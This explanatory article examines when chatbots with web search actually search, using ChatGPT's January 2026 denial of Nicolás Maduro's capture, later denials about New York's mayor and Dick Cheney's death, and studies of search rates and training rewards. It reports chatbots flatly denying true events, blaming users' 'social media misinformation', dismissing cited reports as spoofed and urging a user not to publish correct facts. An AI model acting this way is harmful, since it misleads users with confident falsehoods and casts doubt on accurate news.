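# What fast-moving events reveal about AI models' advertised and actual use of web search

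## How a model with web search answers a question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, following patterns it learned in training from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. The training text ends at some date, so a model without other sources has no information about later events. AI companies have therefore given their models a web search tool, and they advertise chatbots that look up current information. But a model with the tool does not use it for every question, and the reader often cannot tell whether it did. This matters most for news, prices and product releases, where an answer from training may already be wrong.

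### Memory and the knowledge cutoff

During training, software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of its training text. Facts end up in the parameters as a by-product: a program that reliably continues "the capital of France is" with "Paris" holds that fact for practical purposes. When training ends, the developer freezes the parameters. A model's memory is what it can answer from them alone, with no tool. Research papers call this parametric knowledge. (OpenAI also uses "memory" for a ChatGPT feature that saves notes about the user, which is a different thing.)

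The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, which came out in September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. So a new model is already months behind at release, and it falls further behind for as long as people use it. Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its cutoff will be more than a year in the past.

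A model's knowledge does not end as sharply as a single cutoff date suggests. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the end of its training data and one for the end of its reliable knowledge (for Fable 5.1 they coincide). *Dated Data* (2024) introduced a similar distinction between the cutoff a company reports and the "effective" cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia, actually extends. The two often differed drastically, partly because new batches of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain a lot of old text, and partly because the software for removing duplicate pages missed near-copies from earlier years. As an example of the harm, the paper describes a person who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 but an effective knowledge of the tax code from 2022.

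Asking the model for its own cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoff dates that companies state, the dates their models give, and the dates suggested by a test of the models' knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, the company stated January 2025 and the model answered April 2024, while the test found two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024. Claude 3 Opus answered "2021", while the company stated August 2023. These mismatches are understandable, since most of the text a model trains on was written before the model existed and can contain little about it.

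### Why a model may not know the date

Today's date is not in the parameters either. A model that is not given the date can only guess, and it will probably guess one near the end of its training data. Companies usually supply the date in the system prompt, a block of instructions and information that their software places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps do this at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies' programs use the model, so developers using the API have to supply the date themselves.

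Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt for one current model, has a slot that the software fills with the date and time. The prompt instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if speaking to someone from the date in the slot. For questions about current officeholders, Claude is to give its latest information, say it may be out of date, and point to web search. Anthropic explained in a later revision of its *System prompts* that the published prompts cover only some chats with search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search on.

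A system prompt can also carry facts. Anthropic uses the Opus 5 prompt to tell the model that the company suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026, just after the Opus 5 cutoff. A model can also be wrong about events well within its training period. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Anthropic had to state in the prompt for Claude 4.6 that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists data up to August 2025 for the 4.6 models, seven months after the inauguration.

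### One question, step by step

For example, company X might replace its chief executive, Mr Ortiz, with Ms Lund in September 2026, after the model's cutoff. If a user asks in December who the current chief executive is, the correct answer has to come from outside the model's memory.

A question may first go to a router, the part of a product that decides which model and tools to use and how much effort to spend. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. ChatGPT now leaves more of this choice to users, who pick from the thinking levels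 their subscription allows. Some switching is still automatic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who reaches a limit may continue with another model. Anthropic redirects some questions on topics such as cybersecurity from its Fable models to Opus 5.

Such switches can affect the answer about company X, because different models have different cutoffs. Opus 5's cutoff is May 2026 and Fable 5.1's is June. How the routing affects search is mostly not public. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, points out that companies do not disclose how their systems choose when to search. It adds that the systems don't search every time because live search uses resources and makes the user wait. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of the model reading the results.

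The model next decides whether to search. It has no internet connection of its own, so it searches by writing a tool call, a structured request that outside software carries out. The request names the search tool and gives a query. The model "decides" to search when it writes this request instead of starting on an answer. OpenAI tells developers that the model "can choose to search the web or not", depending on the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and scores, and facts about people or organisations that might have changed, but answers directly on established facts, mathematics and creative writing. By that description, the question about company X should lead to a search. The user can also force a search, in ChatGPT by selecting Search from a menu.

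The model usually writes its own query instead of searching for the user's exact sentence. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then try "CHS-114 conference 2025". Both queries contain a year, which is another reason the model needs the date, since a wrong year can bring back old pages. For company X, the query might be "company X CEO 2026".

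The search software returns a list of results. Each result from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a title, an address and a snippet of text. Anthropic's software also reports when the site was last updated. For company X, the list might include the firm's leadership page, a news report on Lund's appointment and an old profile that still describes Ortiz as in charge. OpenAI's reasoning models can then open a page and search it for a phrase. Recent Claude models can write a small program that filters the results, so that only the relevant parts are added to the text the model works from. If the results don't settle the question, the model can search again. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more.

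Finally, the model writes its answer, normally with citations, which are links to pages it drew on. OpenAI distinguishes these citations from the full list of sources consulted, which is often longer. The company also warns ChatGPT users that results and citations can be out of date or wrong. In this example, a model that relied on the old profile would name Ortiz and cite a real page as its source.

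### The tool log and the screen

While all this happens, the provider's software keeps a tool log, its own record of which tool calls ran and what they returned. Anthropic pairs each call in the log with its result by an identifying code. The log matters because its entries do not depend on anything the model writes in its answer about having searched or not. In simplified form, and with invented details, the company X question could leave either of these traces:

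| | The model searches | The model answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Log: tool call | web search, "company X CEO 2026" | none |
| Log: results | leadership page, updated November 2026; news report, September 2026; old profile, 2024 | none |
| Log: page opened | leadership page | none |
| Log: number of searches | 1 | 0 |
| Screen: answer | "Lund is the chief executive of company X." | "Ortiz is the chief executive of company X." |
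| Screen: sources | link to the leadership page | none |

A developer using the API can read such a log along with the answer, though formats differ between providers. A ChatGPT user sees only the bottom two rows. The two answers have the same form and confidence. A missing link is only weak evidence that no search ran, since OpenAI says only that responses using search "may include citations".

### How fast facts change

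Whether the right-hand column does any damage depends on the fact in question. Some facts never change, others change over years, days or minutes:

| The fact changes | Example | An answer from memory, months after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth | as good as on the first day |
| Over years | the chief executive of a company | usually right |
| Over days | the standings in a football league | almost certainly wrong |
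| Over minutes | the price of a share | of no use |

If a fact changes at random moments, on average once every *T* years, the chance that it has changed at least once in the *g* years since the cutoff is 1 − e^(−*g*/*T*). For GPT-6 Astra on 5 December 2026, *g* is 0.6. If chief executives stay in the job for five years on average, the chance that the remembered name is out of date is about 11%. For something that changes weekly, the chance is practically 100%.

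When a model answers without searching, its errors are hardest to notice on facts that change slowly. People don't expect a share price recalled from memory to be right, but a model that never searches would still name the right chief executive in roughly nine cases out of ten, and its wrong answers would look just like its right ones. Product releases are difficult for a different reason, because they follow no regular schedule. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 listed Fable 5.1 among the newest models on 30 October 2026, and by 9 November it listed Fable 5.2.

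For the fastest-moving events, even a web search may not provide current information if it returns stored copies of pages. Developers can restrict OpenAI's search tool to such copies. OpenAI also uses live data feeds for sports, weather and finance.

### Three things "has web search" can mean

The weakest claim is that the tool is available, meaning the model could search if it produced the right tool call. Even availability depends on settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, an administrator can turn search off for a whole workplace, and ChatGPT will then not search even if a user asks it to. Advertising mostly claims only availability. CJR quotes OpenAI's line that "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", which leaves open whether it will choose correctly.

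A stronger claim is that the model uses the tool when a question needs it. Some chatbots denied the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 even though their products had search. An even stronger claim is that the model uses the tool well, which means it writes a good query, finds a current source and gives an answer that matches the source.

In a November 2025 experiment, Kale (2025, *Look It Up*) gave two small commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a search tool and up to two searches per question. One set had 783 questions about fixed facts from before the models' cutoffs, such as who ran a company in 2021. Search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on these from 52% to 85%, and Haiku's from 41% to 75%. For the other set, Kale reworded questions of this kind to ask about the present ("Who is the current CEO of Company X?"). He kept the 288 whose answers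 had changed since the later of the two cutoffs, and checked that an ordinary Google search would find the new answer in the top one or two results. GPT-5-mini got 68% of these right and Haiku got 61%.

The search tool was available for every question, so lack of access explains none of the wrong answers. Neither model got a changed fact right without searching, so accuracy on that set equals the share of questions on which the model searched, multiplied by its accuracy when it did. GPT-5-mini must therefore have searched on at least 68% of the questions. The same score could come from a model that always searches and gets about a third of the answers wrong, or from one that searches on three quarters of the questions and gets nine in ten of those right. Kale found that both models searched often, and attributes the wrong answers mainly to poorly worded queries. Accuracy was also lower on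 questions where a model searched twice, perhaps because those questions were harder.

These were cheap models from a year ago with a tight search budget. Current models may do much better, but the same arithmetic applies to them. To tell whether a model searches too rarely or searches badly, a tester needs the tool log as well as the answers.

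## The capture of Maduro and the chatbots that denied it

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Donald Trump announced the operation on social media within hours, and news outlets including Fortune (2026) reported it the same day. Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, then asked four chatbots about it.

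ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. It said the user's confusion came from "sensational headlines", "social media misinformation" and a tendency to mistake sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with language models including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". Barrett interviewed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about the wrong answers. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, an essay he wrote the same day, Marcus said that Claude and Google's Gemini did not make this mistake.

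Without tool logs, there is no direct evidence of which chatbots searched. But no model's training data included the raid, so Claude and Gemini very probably got the news from a search or some other live source. The other possibility is that they went along with the question. Perplexity's answer objected to the question's "premise", which suggests that the question presented the capture as fact.

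CJR calls Perplexity's answer "technically accurate" because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That seems too generous, since the date applied only to his being president. The statement that no invasion had taken place was undated and false. Both chatbots also treated a surprising event as a false premise and offered the user an explanation of how he had come to believe it. An answer that only named Maduro as president would have been just as out of date, but a reader who had seen the news could have dismissed it more easily.

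### The Tow Center's retest

*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Marcus also blamed language models themselves, which he called "inevitably stuck in the past". The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disagreed with *Wired* in its article for CJR. It repeated Barrett's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center concluded that old training data was not the real problem, and that the retest pointed to "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools".

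The argument is short, and it relies on some premises that the article leaves unstated. Written out in full, it goes something like this:

1. OpenAI did not retrain the model between 3 and 5 January.
2. On 5 January, ChatGPT got the right answer by searching.
3. On 3 January, ChatGPT could have searched, and a search would have found the news.
4. On 3 January, ChatGPT did not search.
5. So the fault on 3 January lay in the decision not to search.

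OpenAI almost certainly did not retrain the model in two days, but ChatGPT runs several models, and a different one may have answered each time. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced the release of a new OpenAI model on 11 December. Its training data ran to 31 August 2025, according to *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) by the Indian news outlet Republic World, so a version with a cutoff of September 2024 was presumably an older model. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reported in mid-December that the fast version of GPT-5.2 was now the default for free users. The news site TestingCatalog had noted at the launch that they would receive it later than paying customers. Neither account's tier is known, but OpenAI may not yet have moved Barrett's to the new model, or he may have picked an old model himself.

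A change of model would not make *Wired*'s explanation correct, because both models' cutoffs fall before January 2026 and either one needed a search to answer correctly. It would change the Tow Center's diagnosis somewhat, since two models that differ in how readily they search could produce the same two results as one model that searches inconsistently. The type of account could matter in the same way. Storyboard18 also reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically switching free users to a reasoning model for harder questions, while ChatGPT's automatic mode for GPT-5.2 still switched between the fast and reasoning versions.

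The Tow Center has good evidence that ChatGPT searched on 5 January. The center published a picture of ChatGPT's answer, which included news more recent than any model's training data.

Barrett's ChatGPT could very probably have searched too. OpenAI had opened the feature to everyone in February 2025, even people without an account, though an administrator can still turn it off for a workplace. It is less certain that a search would have found the news. ChatGPT does not search the same index as Claude or Gemini. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), it uses outside search providers and material that news publishers supply directly. Either source could lag behind events, but OpenAI's listed publishing partners included the Associated Press and Reuters, and both, as Marcus points out, had already reported the capture.

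### Did ChatGPT really not search?

The least supported premise is that ChatGPT did not search on 3 January. A flat "That didn't happen" suggests that it didn't, but a model can also search, receive the right pages and still give the wrong answer. Something like this seems to have happened in Republic World's test, published on 5 January, the day of the Tow Center's retest.

When asked for the article whether Trump had captured Maduro, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, confirmed it and cited several sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts that reported the capture, but presented the reports as speculative. Asked whether the capture was the beginning of a US takeover, it replied "Not yet in the strict sense", which accepts that the capture happened. When it was next asked whether Trump's action was legal, it answered that Trump was not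 the sitting president and that the event was fictitious.

In the same set of questions, ChatGPT used current news for some answers and not for others. The remark about Trump is odd because GPT-5.2's training data extended seven months past the inauguration. An older model with a 2024 cutoff could explain it. But Willison's observation about Claude 4.6 shows that a model can get this wrong even when its training data covers the inauguration, so the remark isn't enough to identify which model was running.

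Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". He did not say how he knew it was a patch, rather than ChatGPT happening to run a search the second time. Either a patch or a search index that had been updated with the news would explain why ChatGPT failed for Barrett and then worked for Marcus and the Tow Center. Neither explains why ChatGPT still called the event fictitious in Republic World's test, unless Republic World ran the test well before publishing the results.

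It is also possible that nothing changed between the tests. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can lead to a search on one run and none on the next. Suppose ChatGPT searched on this question 80% of the time, and always answered correctly when it did. The chance of getting one failure followed by two successes, as Barrett, Marcus and the Tow Center did, would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. With a search rate of 50%, it would be almost the same. Three single runs are too few to distinguish between these rates, or between either rate and a real change by OpenAI. This explanation partly supports the Tow Center's diagnosis, since a model that searches on four runs out of five is making inconsistent decisions about when to search.

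The tool log from 3 January would have separated most of the explanations:

| What may have happened on 3 January | What the tool log would contain | Evidence from the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model could search but did not | no tool call | The same question led to a search on 5 January |
| Search was switched off for the account | no tool call, and no search tool on offer | None; search was open to all users by default |
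| The search ran before the index held the news | a tool call that returned only older pages | ChatGPT answered Marcus correctly a couple of hours later, but Claude and Gemini had the news already |
| The search found the news and the answer rejected it | a tool call that returned reports of the capture | ChatGPT called such reports speculative in Republic World's test |

The Tow Center is right that the cutoff alone does not explain the denial. Every version of ChatGPT had a cutoff before the raid, yet some of its answers were correct. A decision not to search is probably the best explanation for what Barrett saw, but nobody has shown that it is correct. Running the question twenty times on one account, with the log open, would have been more informative than all four published tests combined.

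### Perplexity's fraud flag

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR interprets this to mean that something in the question's wording or context led the system to spend less computing power on it, so the answer may have been based on old data. If so, the fault arose in the router, before any model started writing.

Only Perplexity can check this account. It fits the little that is known, because a flag on one person's question would not affect other people's answers, and Republic World got a correct answer from Perplexity by 5 January. But it doesn't explain why a question about the day's biggest news story would look like fraud, or whether Perplexity ran a cheaper search or none at all. The phrase "as of late 2025" slightly suggests a search. A model whose training data ended in August could not know from memory who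 was president in late 2025, but web pages stored a few weeks earlier would include that information. However, the model may just as well have guessed the date.

If Dwyer's account is correct, a chatbot may not search properly even when a question about recent news obviously requires it. Whether it does can depend on signals that are unrelated to the news and that the user cannot see or correct.

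### What the companies had advertised

Chatbots had failed in much the same way eighteen months earlier, when their makers promised less. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) describes tests from July 2024, the month in which a gunman shot at Trump during a rally in Pennsylvania and President Biden withdrew from the election. Five hours after the shooting, ChatGPT answered that there had been no assassination attempt. Right after Biden's announcement, it still answered that he was running, but it was correct an hour later. Perplexity answered "Was Trump shot?" by stating that there were no reports of anyone being shot, but included accurate information about the incident, with links, in the same answer. It had evidently found relevant pages and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, answered direct questions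 about Biden's withdrawal correctly almost at once.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Post* that ChatGPT was not a real-time product and that its update times varied. A Perplexity spokesperson recommended trusted news outlets for breaking news and said that less than 3% of Perplexity's searches concerned current events.

On 31 October of that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, promising "fast, timely answers with links to relevant web sources", including news and sports scores. So by January 2026 OpenAI could no longer say that ChatGPT was not meant for current events. The line quoted by CJR, that ChatGPT will choose when to search, is more careful, and taken literally it is consistent with what happened to Barrett. In the same sentence, OpenAI tells users they can also start a search manually. That helps only if they suspect the answer is out of date, and an answer that blames "social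 media misinformation" leads them to suspect social media instead.

Perplexity promises more on its help page, where it writes, "Simply ask any question, and it searches the web", and describes content as "sourced from the web in real-time as you ask your questions". Taken literally, this covers every question, including Barrett's. If a fraud flag can reduce or prevent the search, the promise has an exception that Perplexity does not mention on that page.

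In the line CJR quotes, Anthropic claims only that the search tool gives Claude "direct access" to current web content. Claude got the raid right, so its behaviour in this test did not conflict with the advertising. Anthropic makes a stronger claim when it says that Claude searches for recent events.

### Other denials, before and after

The Maduro case had at least one precedent after the launch of ChatGPT search. The Substack newsletter abernathyroad published a conversation from 5 November 2025 in which the author asked ChatGPT what day former US vice president Dick Cheney had died. ChatGPT replied that Cheney was still alive. When the author objected, it attributed the claim to viral posts and memes. The author then pasted a link to a *New York Times* article from the day before.

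In one published test from early March 2026, chatbots did better with an event of similar size. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* asked for a summary of the previous 48 hours of news on the reported death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. ChatGPT and Gemini both described the event instead of denying it, but ChatGPT added speculation about successor councils and public reactions that the search results did not support, and Gemini got the time of the strike wrong. The question was also easier than Barrett's because it included the day's date, the word "reported" and a request for the sources that confirmed the death, which comes close to an instruction to search.

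Seven weeks later, ChatGPT was again denying well-known facts, some of them months old. In *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026), the blogger Abe Gurko describes using ChatGPT on 22 April to edit an essay that mentioned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York since 1 January. ChatGPT insisted that the mayor was Eric Adams, Mamdani's predecessor, but eventually conceded. When Gurko wrote about the argument and showed ChatGPT the finished piece, it warned him not to publish, saying Adams was still mayor.

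*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post from the same month on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a longer dispute, this time about Maduro. ChatGPT maintained that he was still in power in Caracas. It argued that his capture "would dominate every front page" and bring emergency sessions of the United Nations, and said that none of this had happened. This reasoning is sound for someone who has checked the front pages, but a model that has not searched can rely only on the absence of such reports from its training data, which is to be expected whether or not the capture took place. Given a list of outlets that had covered the capture, including CNN, NPR and Al Jazeera, ChatGPT suggested that the list might come from faulty search results or spoofed pages.

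Neither blogger names the model or the type of account, or provides a log, and people are much more likely to write about a chatbot that argues with them than about one that names the mayor correctly. Still, the two cases rule out a slow search index, one of the explanations for Barrett's result, because the web had carried reports of both events for more than three months by April. Either ChatGPT did not search or it rejected what it found.

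In both conversations, the disputed fact also came up while the user was asking for something else. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude does not search when the task is to analyze material already in the conversation. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT similarly, a request to edit an essay would not lead to a search, however recent the events in it. A test made up of direct questions about the news would miss such failures.

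Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, kept the most systematic record from later in the year. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutrally worded questions about claims they were checking, once before publishing each article and again afterwards. They counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Most concerned fake or wrongly captioned images, a different problem from a missing search. One error resembled the denials of Maduro's capture. Grok had falsely attributed a remark about Britain to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its correction, Grok dropped the false quotation but now denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York.

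Full Fact accessed the models through the API, and both OpenAI and Google objected that most people don't use them this way. Google added that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date, and that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. The objection is reasonable, since the consumer products have their own system prompts and search settings, but the evidence that the Gemini website does better comes from Google itself. Full Fact's trial and the other tests all took place before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September, so they don't show how often the current models make this mistake.

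## Deciding whether to search

When ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro, its mistake was probably in the invocation decision, the choice between searching and answering from memory. A model under-searches when it answers from memory about something that has changed since its cutoff, which produces outdated answers. It over-searches when it looks up something it could have answered correctly anyway, or something no search can find out. Over-searching costs money, takes time, and occasionally replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

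Whether a question needs a search can depend on the model's training cutoff. GPT-5.2 has to search to name the mayor of New York who took office in January 2026, while Claude Fable 5.1 has a later cutoff and can answer from memory. A list of "questions that need a search" is therefore valid only for models whose cutoffs its author has checked.

### The accuracy formula

If *s* is the invocation rate, the share of questions on which the model searches, then:

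accuracy = *s* × (accuracy when searching) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy when not searching)

This equation is true by definition, so it holds for any set of questions. A tester can compute the left-hand side from the answers alone but needs the tool log for the right-hand side. For facts that changed after the cutoff, accuracy without searching should be close to zero unless the model can guess the answer.

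A high invocation rate is not good in itself, since a model that searched on every message, even when it didn't need to, would score 100%. To detect over-searching, a test also needs questions that the model can answer from memory.

### "Look It Up" in detail

Kale's November 2025 experiment can serve as an example because he published search counts along with his scores. His 783 questions about fixed facts all mention a time. One asks for the last year before October 2008 in which the Dodgers and the Yankees met in the World Series (1981). His 288 questions about changed facts include "Who is the Finance Minister of South Sudan?", whose answer had changed that month. He asked the questions about changed facts only with the search tool on, and his prompts did not mention searching.

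| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts: right without the tool | 52.3% | 41.4% |
| Fixed facts: right with the tool | 84.6% | 74.7% |
| Changed facts: questions searched | 252 of 288 (87.5%) | 262 of 288 (91.0%) |
| Changed facts: right | 197 (68.4%) | 175 (60.8%) |
| Changed facts: right when it searched | 78% | 67% |
| Changed facts: right when it did not | 0% | 0% |
| Changed facts: wrong after a search | 55 | 87 |
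| Changed facts: wrong without a search | 36 | 26 |

For GPT-5-mini, the formula gives 0.875 × 0.782 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.684. The model got 91 changed facts wrong, and 36 of these errors (about 40%) came from not searching. For Haiku, the formula gives 0.910 × 0.668 + 0.090 × 0 = 0.608, and 26 of its 113 errors (23%) came from not searching.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much each kind of improvement would raise a model's score. If GPT-5-mini had searched on all 288 questions and succeeded as often as it did when it searched, it would have scored 78% instead of 68%. If it had kept its search rate but got every searched question right, it would have scored 87.5%. For Haiku the two figures are 67% and 91%. So both models lost more points after deciding to search than by not searching, though under-searching still lowered GPT-5-mini's score by about ten points. This comparison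 assumes that the skipped questions were no harder than the rest, which has not been established.

Kale counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one of the accepted versions, so some right answers may have been marked wrong because of their wording. This could only have happened on questions where the model searched, because an answer from memory about a changed fact was wrong however it was worded. The true shares of errors due to not searching may therefore be somewhat higher than 40% and 23%.

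The search rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Kale worded many of the questions with cues such as "currently" or "as of now", which people often leave out.

### The facts that had not changed

Kale's breakdown of search outcomes shows that GPT-5-mini searched on 681 of the fixed facts, or 87%, practically the same rate as on the changed facts. Haiku searched on 607 of the fixed facts, or 78%, against 91% of the changed ones. So Haiku distinguished somewhat between a fact about 1981 and a fact about the present, while GPT-5-mini hardly did.

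Many of these searches were useful because, without them, both models answered at most about half of the fixed-fact questions correctly. Searching corrected 295 of GPT-5-mini's answers and 246 of Haiku's. But GPT-5-mini had already answered 243 of its searched questions correctly without the tool, and Haiku 244. Searching could not improve those answers, and it made 33 of GPT-5-mini's and 26 of Haiku's wrong.

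GPT-5-mini's headline scores, 52% without the tool and 85% with it, are higher than its counts allow. Even if it had answered all 102 unsearched questions correctly, the scores would be at most 44% and 78%. The gain is roughly a third of the questions either way, so it is safer to rely on the gain than on the levels.

Kale also asked the models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer about a fixed fact. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Kale measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. With search on, this error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku.

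Kale's explanation, that access to search makes the models overconfident, can only be part of the reason. A model that always stated a confidence of 1 and got 84.6% right would have an error of only 0.15. If both of GPT-5-mini's figures are correct, it must also have been underconfident in some of its right answers. Either way, the confidence a model states with search on is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

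### Time cues in the question

The same version of GPT-5-mini behaved very differently in a test that Pathirage and Srijomkwan published in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026). They gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions, each with "not enough information" as an option. Half were about well-known facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as they could tell. One of these asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

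GPT-5-mini searched on 1% of the well-known facts, compared with 87% of the fixed facts in Kale's experiment. The two sets of questions differ in at least two ways. GPT-5-mini answered 99% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's 200 well-known questions correctly from memory, so searching could have improved few of its answers. Also, only one of the 200 contains a time expression, whereas all of Kale's do. The gap in search rates may be due to the difficulty of the questions, the time expressions or both.

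For three of the models, the results on the news questions can go straight into the formula:

| News questions | GPT-5-mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 92% | 90% | 20% |
| Right when it searched | 84% | 86% | 97% |
| Right when it did not | 65% | 55% | 28% |
| Right overall | 83% | 83% | 42% |
| Share of failures without a search | 17% | 26% | 99% |

Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 questions, but it got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, even though a search could have supplied what was missing. The models' accuracy without a search is well above zero because they could guess. Pathirage and Srijomkwan point out that the question about the metal contains enough hints for an informed guess.

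They then split the news questions by whether the text contained a time cue, such as a year, "recent" or "latest". GPT-5-mini searched on 98% of the questions with a cue and 82% of those without. The figures were 99% and 77% for Grok, and 34% and 2% for Mistral. This is the best evidence that wording influences the decision, but it compares different questions. A cleaner test would use the same question with and without the cue.

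The test has other weaknesses, most of which its authors report. They ran each question once, some of the answer keys are wrong, and a few questions refer to "the article" without naming it. Their software recorded a search on every question for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether or not one had run, and they could not interpret the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku either. Their prompt told models to search only for current information or obscure facts, but by mistake GPT-5-mini never received it. This instruction may have made Mistral search less, but Grok received it too and still searched on nine in ten news questions.

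### Instructions, cost and the type of model

System prompts also contain instructions about searching. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Willison highlights a new instruction for Claude to try a tool, such as search, before asking the user for missing information. Claude also reads a description of each tool. Anthropic does not publish these descriptions, which Willison considers arguably more important than the prompt. When he asked Claude for them, it listed over twenty tools, including separate ones for web search, sports data and weather.

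For chats with search off, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff. If the model follows this, it won't repeat the "That didn't happen" answer about Maduro. Anthropic hasn't published the prompts for chats with search on, but Willison quotes one line from the Opus 5 prompt that tells Claude to check for newer information about the suspension of the two Claude models "when it can search".

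Cost and delay give companies a reason to limit searching, as CJR noted. But in *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models given a limit on tool calls often exceeded it and used too many of their calls on questions where a tool helped little.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined logs of real conversations and found that reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking searched more often than other models on the same platforms. People may save their research questions for reasoning models, which would explain part of the difference. If the models themselves account for the rest, users on a fast default model get fewer searches for the same question. The share of ChatGPT conversation turns with a web search rose steadily into 2026, and the share for Grok and DeepSeek rose sharply early that year. The logs alone cannot show how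 many of the additional searches were necessary.

### What training rewards

Much of a model's searching behaviour probably comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the scoring method affects searching.

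After 50 training steps, a small model rewarded only for right answers hardly ever answered without searching. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. This is to be expected, since searching often helps and the reward didn't penalize it.

They then subtracted a fixed penalty for each search. The model stopped making searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the model without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust as the model learns. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

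Their own method has the model attempt each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled. If it succeeds often enough without search, it loses reward for every search on that question. If it succeeds only with search, it loses reward only for searches beyond the fewest that led to a right answer. The penalties begin once accuracy stops improving. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy on seven test sets. The most accurate rival method reached 49.8% with 2.19 searches.

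The method has a drawback when facts change. Suppose one training question is about a company's chief executive, and the model can answer it correctly without searching. Training then discourages searching on that question, and probably on similar ones. If the company has a new chief executive a year later, the model should search but has been trained not to. Tang and colleagues used standard test sets with fixed answers, so their results could not show this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the rewards they use, so it is unclear whether their training has the same effect.

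### Over-searching

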